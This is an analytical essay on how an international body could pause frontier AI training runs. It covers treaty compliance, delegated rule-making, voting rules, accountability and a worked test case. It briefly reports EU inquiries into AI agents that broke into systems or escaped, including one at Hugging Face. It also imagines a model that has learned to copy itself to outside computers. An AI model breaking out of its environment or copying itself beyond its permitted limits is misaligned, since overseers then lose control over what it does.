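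Scholars have long debated why states obey treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly comply, because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests and because repeatedly reconsidering their commitments takes effort. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or the time needed to make changes. They therefore recommended openness, technical help and ways of settling disputes, and thought sanctions were usually too expensive and too rare to matter.

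George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance figures may show only that states sign what costs them little. A treaty that asks governments to do roughly what they would have done anyway will have an excellent record without any enforcement. The more a treaty demands, the more a state gains by cheating while the others comply. In simple terms, a self-interested government keeps its promise if

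chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

and a more demanding treaty raises the right-hand side. On this argument, the record of undemanding treaties tells us little about an AI treaty that would make a country give up a lead over its rivals.

The history of oil pollution rules supports parts of both views. From the 1950s, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but governments rarely caught captains who broke them. Later rules required tankers to have equipment that reduced discharges, such as separate tanks for ballast water. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in the 1990s that nearly all owners complied, although the equipment was expensive and many had ignored the discharge limits. This counts against the idea that states and companies obey rules only when compliance is cheap. But enforcement mattered too, because port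 officials could see whether a ship had the equipment and detain those without it.

Negotiators of an AI treaty can follow the example of the oil tanker rules and write duties about things an inspector can see, such as whether chips are running. But good inspections only make violations more likely to be detected. A host state that openly keeps training models has already accepted that others will know, so the outcome depends on what penalties they can impose on it.

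### The test case with treaty-based power

Suppose the host has ratified a treaty with three relevant duties. Developers must test models during training. The host must report a positive result to the international body within three days. Training must stop within one day of a positive result and not resume until independent testers have tried to repeat it. The company finds the dangerous capability on day 48 of 96, so the chips should be idle by day 49.

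The host reports the result on day 51 but disputes it and lets the run continue. Under this treaty, the body can find a breach without settling the scientific argument, because the duty to pause depends on the company's own test. Inspectors only need to confirm that the result exists and that the cluster is still drawing 420 megawatts. If they finish on day 54 and the board takes a week to meet, it can find the host in breach on day 61. With a vaguer duty to stop "dangerous" training, the testers would have needed two weeks before the board could begin.

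A strict rule like this gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly for bad results. The treaty would therefore have to specify which tests to run and when, and let outsiders watch some of them.

If the host conceals the result instead, the body depends on a whistleblower. Another member might take a week to decide the story is credible and demand a challenge inspection on day 55. The chemical weapons timetable allows 12 hours' notice, 108 hours to get inside and 84 hours of work, so the inspectors would finish on day 64. They would need the right to read test records and run the saved copy of the model, since everyone already knows the building and the chips are there.

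The host might also dispute how the treaty defines training. Disputes about nuclear safeguards agreements can go to binding arbitration, but a state cannot use it to challenge the board's finding that the agency could not verify its compliance. A similar clause would stop the host from using up the remaining weeks in legal argument.

The breach could still be worthwhile for the host. By day 61, the model has received another 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of training since the test, and the run has 35 days left. The board can report the breach to every member, which may give them lawful grounds to retaliate, but it cannot order the company to switch off the chips.

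## Delegating power to make new binding decisions

With delegated power, the board could order the host to switch off the chips, even if the treaty's negotiators had not foreseen the danger the testers found. Governments seldom promise to obey decisions before knowing what they will be, but a treaty on frontier AI would become outdated so quickly that they may have to either delegate some decisions or rely on obsolete rules.

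### Why fixed treaty text ages quickly

Better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A fixed ceiling on computation therefore permits more and more capable models. After t years, a developer who stays under the ceiling can achieve what would have taken

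3^t × the ceiling

on the day the negotiators chose it. An AI treaty that took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention, a little over four years after signature, would start with a ceiling roughly 100 times too high.

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years' progress at once. Some advances could make the text irrelevant. For example, a limit on training does little if developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation while it works on a problem.

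Negotiators could avoid delegation by putting a fixed formula in the treaty, such as dividing the ceiling by three every year. But if dividing by two turned out to be right, the ceiling would be more than seven times too strict after five years, and the formula could not respond to a sudden jump. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches earlier models' performance with less computation. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^24, for example, the threshold could fall to a fifth of its old level. Someone would still need the authority to choose the tests, decide when a result was reliable and change the threshold.

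### Ways to bind states without a new treaty

International organisations have several procedures for making new rules without asking every parliament to ratify them. These procedures differ mainly in who votes and how a state can avoid being bound by a rule it opposes.

| Device | Vote | Whom it binds | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization regulations | Simple majority of the member states voting | Every member that does not object | Reject the rules, or enter a reservation, by a deadline |
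| Civil aviation standards | Two-thirds of a council of 36 states | Every member that does not report a difference | Notify the organisation of the difference |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Every party | Leave the treaty, with a year's notice |
| Euratom's control of fissile material | Majority of the European Commission | Civil users in member states | Go to court, or leave Euratom |
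| Security Council decisions under Chapter VII | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | Every UN member | None, but a permanent member can veto the decision beforehand |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | Majority of the European Commission | Companies that supply models in the EU | Go to court, or leave the EU market |

The first two devices rely on tacit consent, meaning that a government has to follow a new rule unless it objects. The International Maritime Organization often uses this method. In June 2024, members of the World Health Organization amended their rules on disease outbreaks to add a new highest level of alert, the pandemic emergency. The changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not objected. The United States had rejected them that July.

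An AI body could use this procedure to change the rules for incident reports. Most governments would probably accept a new reporting form or a shorter deadline, and they would not need a parliamentary vote each time. The procedure would not work for a pause order, because the government with jurisdiction over the developer would opt out.

Countries have more to lose by opting out under the civil aviation procedure. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. A country that cannot meet a standard has to report the difference. Other members need to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum, so a country with lower standards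 risks having its aircraft turned away. Governments could similarly agree to admit foreign AI models only from countries that apply common tests. This would put pressure on a host that wanted to export its models, but not on one that wanted a model for its own armed forces. The procedure is also not especially fast, since the tracking standard applied only from November 2018.

### Rules that bind the states that lose the vote

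The Montreal Protocol goes further, because a party cannot opt out of an adjustment to the treaty's limits. In September 2007 the parties adjusted the limits on HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, to end their production ten years earlier. But the parties can adjust limits only on chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new chemical they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

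That boundary would suit an AI treaty. For instance, two-thirds of the members could lower a training ceiling from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP, but extending the treaty to the use of finished models would require new parliamentary approval. A government would know which subject it had delegated, though not the future limits.

Euratom, which six European countries founded in 1957, owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in its member states. Companies that lawfully hold the material may use it as they like, so Euratom's ownership is much weaker than that proposed in 1946 for the Atomic Development Authority. But the European Commission can punish a company that breaks the rules on accounting for its material, including by taking the material away. In 1990, after a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake, the Commission placed the factory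 under outside administration for four months. Under the treaty, the host government must agree to the choice of administrator.

An international body could own frontier AI chips, much as Euratom owns fissile material, and let each company use them until it broke a rule. The body's legal claim to the chips would be clear, but it would need the host country's police to enforce that claim. Euratom's system also excludes military material, so copying it would create the same loophole as the military exemption in nuclear safeguards.

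The Security Council has the widest power to make new binding decisions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once it has identified a threat to peace, it can give orders that every UN member must obey. It passed Resolution 1373, on terrorist financing, 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. In April 2004, after a Pakistani-led network was exposed for selling nuclear technology, the Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to ban terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Both votes were unanimous. Many governments then took years to pass the necessary laws, and the committee that monitors their progress cannot punish them.

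A similar resolution could order every country to register its large AI clusters within months. However, the United States and China are permanent members, so either could block the resolution or later veto an order directed at itself.

### The European Commission's powers over AI companies

The European Commission may be the only body above national level that can already give frontier AI developers binding orders. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models, and make a provider reduce a risk or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, slightly more than the chip rental for the whole run in the test case.

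The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these powers are separate. The Commission can also update the law's computation threshold without a full new law, though the European Parliament and the member governments can block the change by objecting in time.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. In late August its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and copyright. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent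 Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The European Commission says it prefers to talk with providers before using its formal powers.

It is unclear how far these powers cover models still in the laboratory. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release. But some lawyers think the law applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission could not stop the run in the test case while the model stayed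 inside the data centre.

This is real delegation, since no minister votes on whether to fine a particular company. It was relatively easy for EU governments to accept because most leading developers are foreign. Bloomberg notes that the proceedings could increase tension with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

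Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, published the fullest plan for delegated power over AI in November 2025. Their draft agreement would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until it is safe to do so. They think this could take decades. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

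- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer may train without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Models that already exist may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

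These limits were strict even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training. The cluster in the test case would reach the banned level after about two hours and twenty minutes.

Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP but two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule easily but would find it much harder to break the ban. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, which would otherwise keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model. This restriction would be far more intrusive than chip inspections because it would limit what scientists may study and publish.

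An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, the Technical Body could order a pause in one training run or in a whole class of them. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the computation thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

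Each Council member can veto any decision of the Technical Body, including an order to pause. The Council also needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection, find a violation or extend an emergency change. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Guizhou. It is unclear whether members can also veto an emergency change during its first thirty days. One clause says that such changes remain in effect for that period, but the drafters' commentary suggests that a veto could cancel one at once.

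Some vetoes in the draft make it stricter, however. Either country's inspector can stop a run between the two thresholds from starting. A single veto of a pause order has the opposite effect, because it lets training continue. The drafters could correct this by keeping a pause in force until all Council members agreed to lift it. A host would then need its rival's consent to resume training, which would make the agreement much more effective but also make it much harder to get countries to sign.

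Countries outside the Council would have no veto. Its two members could amend the entire agreement by consensus, and the amendment would take effect for everyone. Countries such as France or Kenya could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote against a new duty or decline to ratify it. They would be delegating a great deal of power to Washington and Beijing, which would delegate very little themselves. This open-ended amendment power would probably also fail the German constitutional court's conditions.

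Scher and his colleagues reply that their design reflects where AI power lies, and that a small Council can react faster. They expect that other important countries may negotiate seats. Each new seat would make the Council more representative but add another veto over every pause.

### How much states really delegate

The draft fits a pattern that Guzman and Landsidle described in 2008. They examined the delegations that critics of international organisations feared most and found that states had nearly always kept a way out. For example, two-thirds of the International Labour Organization's members can change its constitution if half of the ten largest industrial countries agree. But its labour conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and members can leave. The World Trade Organization's rules allow votes on some changes, but its members had always decided by consensus. The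 parties to the Montreal Protocol had also made every adjustment by consensus.

Guzman and Landsidle also drew on Barbara Koremenos's sample of nearly a hundred agreements. None gave an outside body the power to make new rules. Only seven gave it to the member states collectively, and some of those may have required a unanimous vote. Guzman and Landsidle accepted that the European Union and the Security Council were large exceptions, but they thought both came from the unusual circumstances after the Second World War and that neither had started a wider trend.

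The essay is convincing about how rarely states delegate, but less so about unused voting rules. A government that knows it will lose a vote may settle for a compromise, which is then recorded as a consensus. Counting votes therefore cannot show whether the threat of a vote mattered in 2007, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end HCFC production sooner. The essay also mentions Resolution 1373 only in a footnote, as one example of the Security Council's binding decisions, although the resolution was general, permanent and binding on the whole world, which makes it hard to distinguish from legislation.

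Events since 2008 mostly support them. The United States used its right to reject the new health regulations, and the main new delegation over AI took place within the EU, which they had already treated as a special case. The leading AI countries are therefore likely to demand a veto, an opt-out or a military exemption if anyone proposes an international power to halt training runs.

Guzman and Landsidle found a modest precedent in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets a majority of the agency's board update the lists of activities, equipment and materials that countries must declare, without asking each country to ratify the change. A similar power could keep a register of AI chips current as manufacturers released new designs. Inspectors could then keep track of the chips, though the power would not let anyone stop a training run.

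### The case for delegation

An authority with delegated power can make new binding decisions faster than states can renegotiate a treaty. Its officials, if they have followed a training run from the start, can also judge a sudden result better than diplomats who meet twice a year. Even if these officials know less than the developer, they can act on a danger that a test has demonstrated.

It also allows decisions that leave one country worse off. Suppose a pause would benefit each of nine countries by 10 units and harm the host by 50. The ten countries together would gain 40, but the host would block the pause if decisions had to be unanimous. The nine could instead pay the host 50 and still gain 40 between them, so nobody would need the power to overrule it. Payment might work if the host's only loss were the $14 million a day in idle chips. But a host that feared losing a military lead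 might refuse any sum, and governments might start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop.

The most important argument for delegating this power is that a government may sincerely intend to stop at a danger threshold but expect to change its mind when the moment comes. Governments are similarly tempted to cut interest rates before elections, and many have given that decision to independent central banks. Two rival AI powers could both benefit from delegating the decision to pause if they did so before either knew whose model would cross the threshold first. The host in the test case would have less to fear from its rival if the same body could stop the rival too. This works only if each side believes the body would act against the other, so monitoring has to come before the power to pause.

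### The case against it

A central body's mistake can affect every country at once. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid, the Security Council unanimously blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. The bombers were Islamist extremists. The Council had relied on Spain's government, and no member had an independent account of what had happened. A body that relied on one government's test of an AI model could make the same kind of mistake, and every country would then follow the false finding.

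Time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken pause. In the test case, an unnecessary one-month pause would cost the company about $420 million, while releasing a dangerous model might be irreversible. This favours short pauses but not necessarily long bans, since a ban lasting decades could delay medicines that better models would have helped to discover. A mistaken approval would be worse if it came from an international body, because governments that trusted it might stop doing their own tests.

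Consent is a harder problem. McGinnis (2009) argued in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* that international delegation creates even greater problems of control and democracy than delegation within a country. Voters can remove a government that appoints a bad regulator, but they have little influence over an official who answers to many governments. Hathaway (2008) had argued in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* that delegation does not meaningfully reduce states' freedom, because an international body controls them only for as long as they agree to it. This argument works well for governments that can easily leave, but less well for citizens, who may live for years under powers that an earlier parliament delegated and no later one has approved. Narrow powers and expiry dates would help, since parliaments would have to renew their consent.

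Powerful members could also misuse the authority. A majority might halt a foreign company's training run to protect its own companies, or demand access to a model in order to copy it. Under the Scher draft, the United States and China could keep stricter limits on everyone else while approving exceptions for themselves. The drafters acknowledge that governments could abuse monitored data centres and the tracking of researchers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That risk may justify an agreement, but it doesn't show why only two governments should control it. Independent courts and different voting rules could make abuse harder without giving up on a pause.

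### The test case with delegated power

The run in the test case would break the Scher agreement on its first day. Suppose instead that the United States and China had created the same institutions but set a much higher ceiling, and that their inspectors had approved the run. The Technical Body has monitors at the site, so it learns of the pathogen result on day 48, when the company does.

Under a design with vetoes, the monitors repeat the main part of the test, and the Technical Body orders a pause on day 50. If the host is South Korea and has no seat on the Council, it must obey. If the host is the United States or China, it vetoes the order and the training continues.

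The director-general could then use the emergency power to lower the ceiling to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the run has already passed. If the thirty-day clause takes priority over the veto, the host would have to keep the chips idle until day 80. Independent testers would have two weeks to repeat the full experiment, and governments would have another two weeks to discuss it. The host might change its mind when it saw the evidence. If it did not, it would refuse to extend the lower ceiling, the old one would return, and the run would finish on day 126, thirty days late. Because the host would accept only a month's delay and keep the final decision, this is probably the power in the draft that a strong state could most easily accept, provided the drafters made clear that no member could veto it during the thirty days.

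*Without vetoes.* Suppose a council of 15 governments decides by a two-thirds majority and the host cannot block the result. The Technical Body orders a provisional pause on day 50. The testers confirm the danger on day 64, and on day 71 the council votes 11 to 4 to keep the run stopped until the company shows that the model no longer helps novices make pathogens. Under the treaty with fixed duties, all the board could do on day 61 was declare a breach. This council can set conditions for restarting, and it could also have acted on a danger that no test in the treaty covered, such as a model that had learned to copy itself to outside computers.

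The host now has a legal duty to keep the chips off, but it still wants the model. The council can compel the company only through the host's officials or, if the host has passed the necessary law, its courts. If the officials let the run restart on day 72, the model will be complete by day 118.

Removing the veto could also keep out the United States and China, the most likely hosts of such a run. Neither has ever let a majority of other governments give it orders on a matter so close to its national security. If both stayed out, the council's orders would bind only countries that probably had no run of this size to stop.

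## Setting voting rules and holding the body to account

A council that can outvote the country hosting a training run needs rules on how many votes a decision requires and who can challenge it. Its members also have to supervise the officials who test models and propose pauses, and those officials will know more about the subject than most governments. Political scientists often study this problem with principal-agent theory, which economists developed for relationships such as that between a company's owners and managers.

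### Why officials drift and what restrains them

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) treats an international organisation as an agent and its member states as principals, who grant it authority on conditions and can take that authority back. The agent may not do what the states want. It can shirk by making too little effort, as when an inspector approves a developer's chip records without reading them. It can also move policy towards its own preferences, which the paper calls slippage, as when a director-general who opposes all frontier training keeps finding reasons to delay harmless runs.

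The theory separates discretion, which principals grant on purpose, from autonomy, the freedom an agent still has once the principals' controls are working. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion to choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues judge that the inspectors had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

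Principals can screen agents before hiring them, monitor their work and punish bad behaviour. In an AI body, the main controls might look like this:

| Control | What members can do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | List the body's powers and give them an expiry date | The list omits a new danger |
| Appointments | Check candidates for expertise and conflicts of interest | One member blocks every candidate |
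| Budget | Cut programmes that stray from the mandate | A large contributor withholds money to stop an investigation |
| Reporting | Demand regular reports and send in auditors | Reports reveal secrets, or nobody reads them |
| Dismissal | Remove a director-general who abuses the office | Members remove one for doing the job |

In April 2002, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its Brazilian head, José Bustani, after he tried to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani believed that Washington feared inspections would weaken its case for war. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year, but by then somebody else had the post. An AI treaty could require an independent tribunal to hear the case before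 any dismissal, with the director-general suspended on full pay in the meantime if the charge was serious.

*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) compared sixteen UN institutions and found that staffing rules favouring the organisation led to unwanted independence when combined with either wide access to outside groups or both broad authority and a vague mandate. The finding about outside groups appears to conflict with Lall's finding that organisations with outside partners performed better. Both may be right, because partners help officials resist governments whether or not the governments' objections are justified. The finding about authority and mandates is easier to apply. An AI body's staff should be free to decide how to test a model, but the treaty should specify precisely which models they may test.

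Barnett and Finnemore objected that principal-agent theory requires researchers to assume in advance what an organisation wants. They thought officials often go wrong out of habit. Before 1980, for example, the UN refugee agency regarded sending refugees home as one of three solutions, alongside settling them where they were or in a third country, and insisted that any return be safe and voluntary. Over the years it began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as building peace. Barnett and Finnemore argued that small exceptions became normal practice and that more refugees went home against their will. They took the idea that exceptions can become normal from a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and used the refugee agency only as an illustration because they knew of no research on this process in international organisations.

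An AI body could slip in the same way. Its first director might let a run continue during a retest because the developer had a good record, and ten years later new staff might think this was the usual procedure. Requiring staff to publish every exception and having outsiders review the whole list each year would help more than budget cuts, which would not correct such a habit.

### What the voting rule does to the chance of a pause

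Suppose that each member of a council independently favours a pause with probability p. If all n members must agree, the chance of a pause is

p^n

With p at 0.9, two veto holders both agree 81 per cent of the time, five agree 59 per cent of the time and fifteen only 21 per cent. A two-thirds vote of fifteen needs ten votes. Its chance of passing is

the sum, for k = 10 to 15, of C(15, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(15 − k)

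where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of fifteen. That comes to 99.8 per cent. If the evidence is weaker and each member favours a pause with probability 0.6, the two-thirds vote passes 40 per cent of the time and a unanimous vote about once in 2,000.

But governments do not vote independently. The host in the test case will vote no whatever the testers find, and its allies may follow. In the next table, the two-thirds rule still applies and every other government still favours the pause with probability 0.9.

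| Certain to vote no | Chance of ten votes for a pause |
|---|---|
| The host | 99% |
| The host and two allies | 89% |
| The host and three allies | 70% |
| The host and four allies | 35% |
| The host and five allies | 0% |

In the version of the test case without vetoes, the council voted 11 to 4, so the host could have kept training with only two more supporters.

Rival blocs make the problem worse. Suppose that five members always vote with the host and five always vote with its rival. The pause then needs the votes of all five remaining members, the only ones whose votes depend on the evidence. Its chance of passing falls to 59 per cent, the same as if those five held vetoes. Requiring a majority in each bloc would protect the host from a hostile vote, but it would bring back the veto.

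Members voting alike can also help. If all fifteen trust the same test and follow its result, a unanimous yes may be nearly as likely as a single member's yes, at about 90 per cent instead of the 21 per cent expected if they decided independently. Joint testing could therefore help a council as much as changing its voting rule, though it would not prevent a shared mistake like the Security Council's over the Madrid bombings.

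### Decisions that stand unless members stop them

The default outcome matters as much as the number of votes required. Suppose each of fifteen members favours a pause with probability 0.5. If starting a pause requires a two-thirds vote, it passes 15 per cent of the time. If officials can order a pause and ending it requires a two-thirds vote, it stays in place 85 per cent of the time.

The European Union adopted a rule of this kind for government borrowing in 2011. When the European Commission recommends fining a eurozone country that has repeatedly broken the limits, the fine stands unless a weighted majority of governments rejects it within ten days. But in 2016, after Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, the Commission recommended fines of zero. Reversing the default makes it harder for governments to vote down a decision, so they have more reason to pressure the officials before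 the vote.

### How the World Trade Organization lost its appeals court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the default at nearly every stage of a trade dispute. Under the agreement it replaced in 1995, all members had to agree before a panel could hear a case and again before its ruling took effect, so the accused country could block both. This blocking frustrated the United States, which threatened its trading partners with sanctions of its own. Negotiators then changed the rule in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, under which members set up a panel, adopt its report and authorise retaliation unless they decide by consensus not to. Consensus means that no member at the meeting formally objects, so the winner can save a ruling by objecting to its rejection.

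Brazil is relying on this rule now. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs of up to 37.5 per cent. An accused country can block such a request only once, so the panel will be set up automatically if Brazil asks again on 17 December, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026).

The losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. But the negotiators kept the ordinary consensus rule for appointing those judges, so any one country could block an appointment. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) recounts that the Obama administration declined to support a second term for an American judge in 2011. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, complaining of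 "abstract discussions" in his opinions. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three judges it needed to hear a case.

The paralysis also affects the lower panels, because members cannot adopt a panel's report until any appeal is over. A losing country can now leave a ruling unresolved by appealing to a court that has no judges. The WTO's legal director counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In February the United States, which blocks the appointment of new judges, itself appealed a ruling on its tax credits to this court (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On 25 September it blocked, for the 100th time, a proposal to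 start choosing new judges (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). About 130 members support that proposal.

The United States complains that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded the mandate governments had given it. In its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the office of the US Trade Representative accused the judges of missing their 90-day deadline, treating their own rulings as precedent and inventing duties that no government had accepted. It said rules from "three individuals sitting in Geneva" lacked democratic legitimacy. In April 2026 the office still called limits on the judges vital to US sovereignty, according to *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*. The judges' defenders reply that the judges had too few resources and had to apply vague texts. Some other WTO members shared parts of the American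 complaint, but very few thought it justified closing the Appellate Body.

WTO members can correct the judges by adopting an official interpretation of the treaties with a three-quarters majority, but in thirty years they have never done so. According to one explanation cited in *A framework for WTO reform* (Pauwelyn, 2026), members guarded their vetoes over any change to the rules because enforcement was automatic. The judges' readings therefore stood, and a country that disliked them was left with the harsher option of blocking judges' appointments.

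Members still use the system despite the paralysis and have brought 55 new disputes, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). By March, 61 members had joined a substitute appeals arrangement, which had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined it.

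The founders of an AI body could copy the WTO's automatic rulings while avoiding its weakness in appointments. The treaty could keep judges and council officers in post until members chose successors, and settle a deadlock by a vote or by drawing lots from an approved list. It should state explicitly that officials may stay past their terms, because one American complaint was that WTO judges kept deciding cases after theirs had ended. Members would also need a workable way to correct officials, such as a two-thirds vote to change how the body interprets the treaty in future cases. If they can correct officials only by disabling the whole body, a powerful member may eventually do that.

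### Remedies for people outside the council

Voting rules protect governments, but an international decision can also harm people who have no vote. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. He had not seen the evidence against him, and the UN had no court where he could challenge it.

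Kadi sued in the European Union, which had put the UN list into its own law. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The judges said they were reviewing only the EU's measure, not the Security Council's decision, though an EU country could hardly obey both the court and the Council. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court again ruled for him, holding that the EU needed sufficient evidence for at least one of its reasons and had none for any of them.

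By then the Security Council had removed Kadi from the list after eleven years. It had also created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases. In 2011 it adopted another reversed default, one that protects individuals. The ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name now takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council.

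A company facing a pause order would probably make Kadi's arguments in its own country's courts. Those courts would be more likely to respect the order if an international tribunal had already examined the evidence. The tribunal could hear the company within a week of the order, while the chips stayed idle. It could appoint security-cleared lawyers to challenge, on the company's behalf, any evidence too sensitive to show the company.

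An international body can cause physical harm as well as make wrong decisions. In October 2010, sewage from a UN peacekeeping base in Haiti contaminated a tributary of the country's main river. The troops there came from Nepal, where cholera was common, while Haiti had no record of the disease in at least a century. The epidemic that followed killed about 10,000 people and infected some 800,000.

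The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to settle claims, but nobody set it up. In 2013 the UN refused compensation to 5,000 victims, saying their claims would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York. In 2016 a US appeals court held that the UN kept its immunity even though it had offered them no alternative. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised that December and proposed a $400 million programme, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

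International bodies need some immunity, or a hostile host government could tie up their inspectors in its own courts. The Haitian case shows why promising alternative remedies is not enough unless the judges and money are already in place. An AI inspectorate might leak a model's weights or order a costly pause after a faulty test. The founders could set up a claims tribunal and buy insurance before the first inspection.

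### Whether the body could be democratic

In 1999 the American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that international organisations could be democratic. He argued that citizens already have little control over their own country's foreign policy, which few of them follow closely. Control over an international body would require public debate, rival parties and informed voters across many countries, and enough shared identity for losers to accept the result. He also saw no obviously fair way to weight the votes of countries of different sizes. If each country had one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have more than 100,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India.

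Dahl thought people should see international organisations as systems of bargaining among officials and politicians, and count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage of joining. He did not conclude that governments should abolish them.

Andrew Moravcsik, who studies European politics, replied that critics compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. Democracies let central banks set interest rates and judges decide criminal trials. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane argued in 2005 that elections are only one kind of accountability, and that courts, funders, markets, other organisations and public reputation can also restrain those who hold power. Keohane, Moravcsik and Stephen Macedo later argued that international bodies can improve democracy at home, for instance by limiting the influence of special interests or supplying better information.

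These replies are stronger for inspection than for a pause. Voters can accept technical staff checking chip records, just as they accept central bankers. A pause lasting years would affect their lives far more, and they would reasonably want a say in it. A treaty could let the council order a short pause but require national parliaments to vote on it after a fixed time. That would give citizens more control, but also give governments another chance to defect.

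### What surveys have found

In surveys, the public supports binding international institutions more than most governments do. For a 2013 paper, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked roughly 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary climate agreements whose features varied at random. People preferred agreements that cost less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

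In 2024 Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli published an experiment on public support for a world government, a far more ambitious project than an AI authority. It included more than 40,000 people in 17 countries. Support was higher when the government was described as democratic and limited to global problems such as climate change. Americans were among the least supportive, which is a problem for an AI authority that needs US participation.

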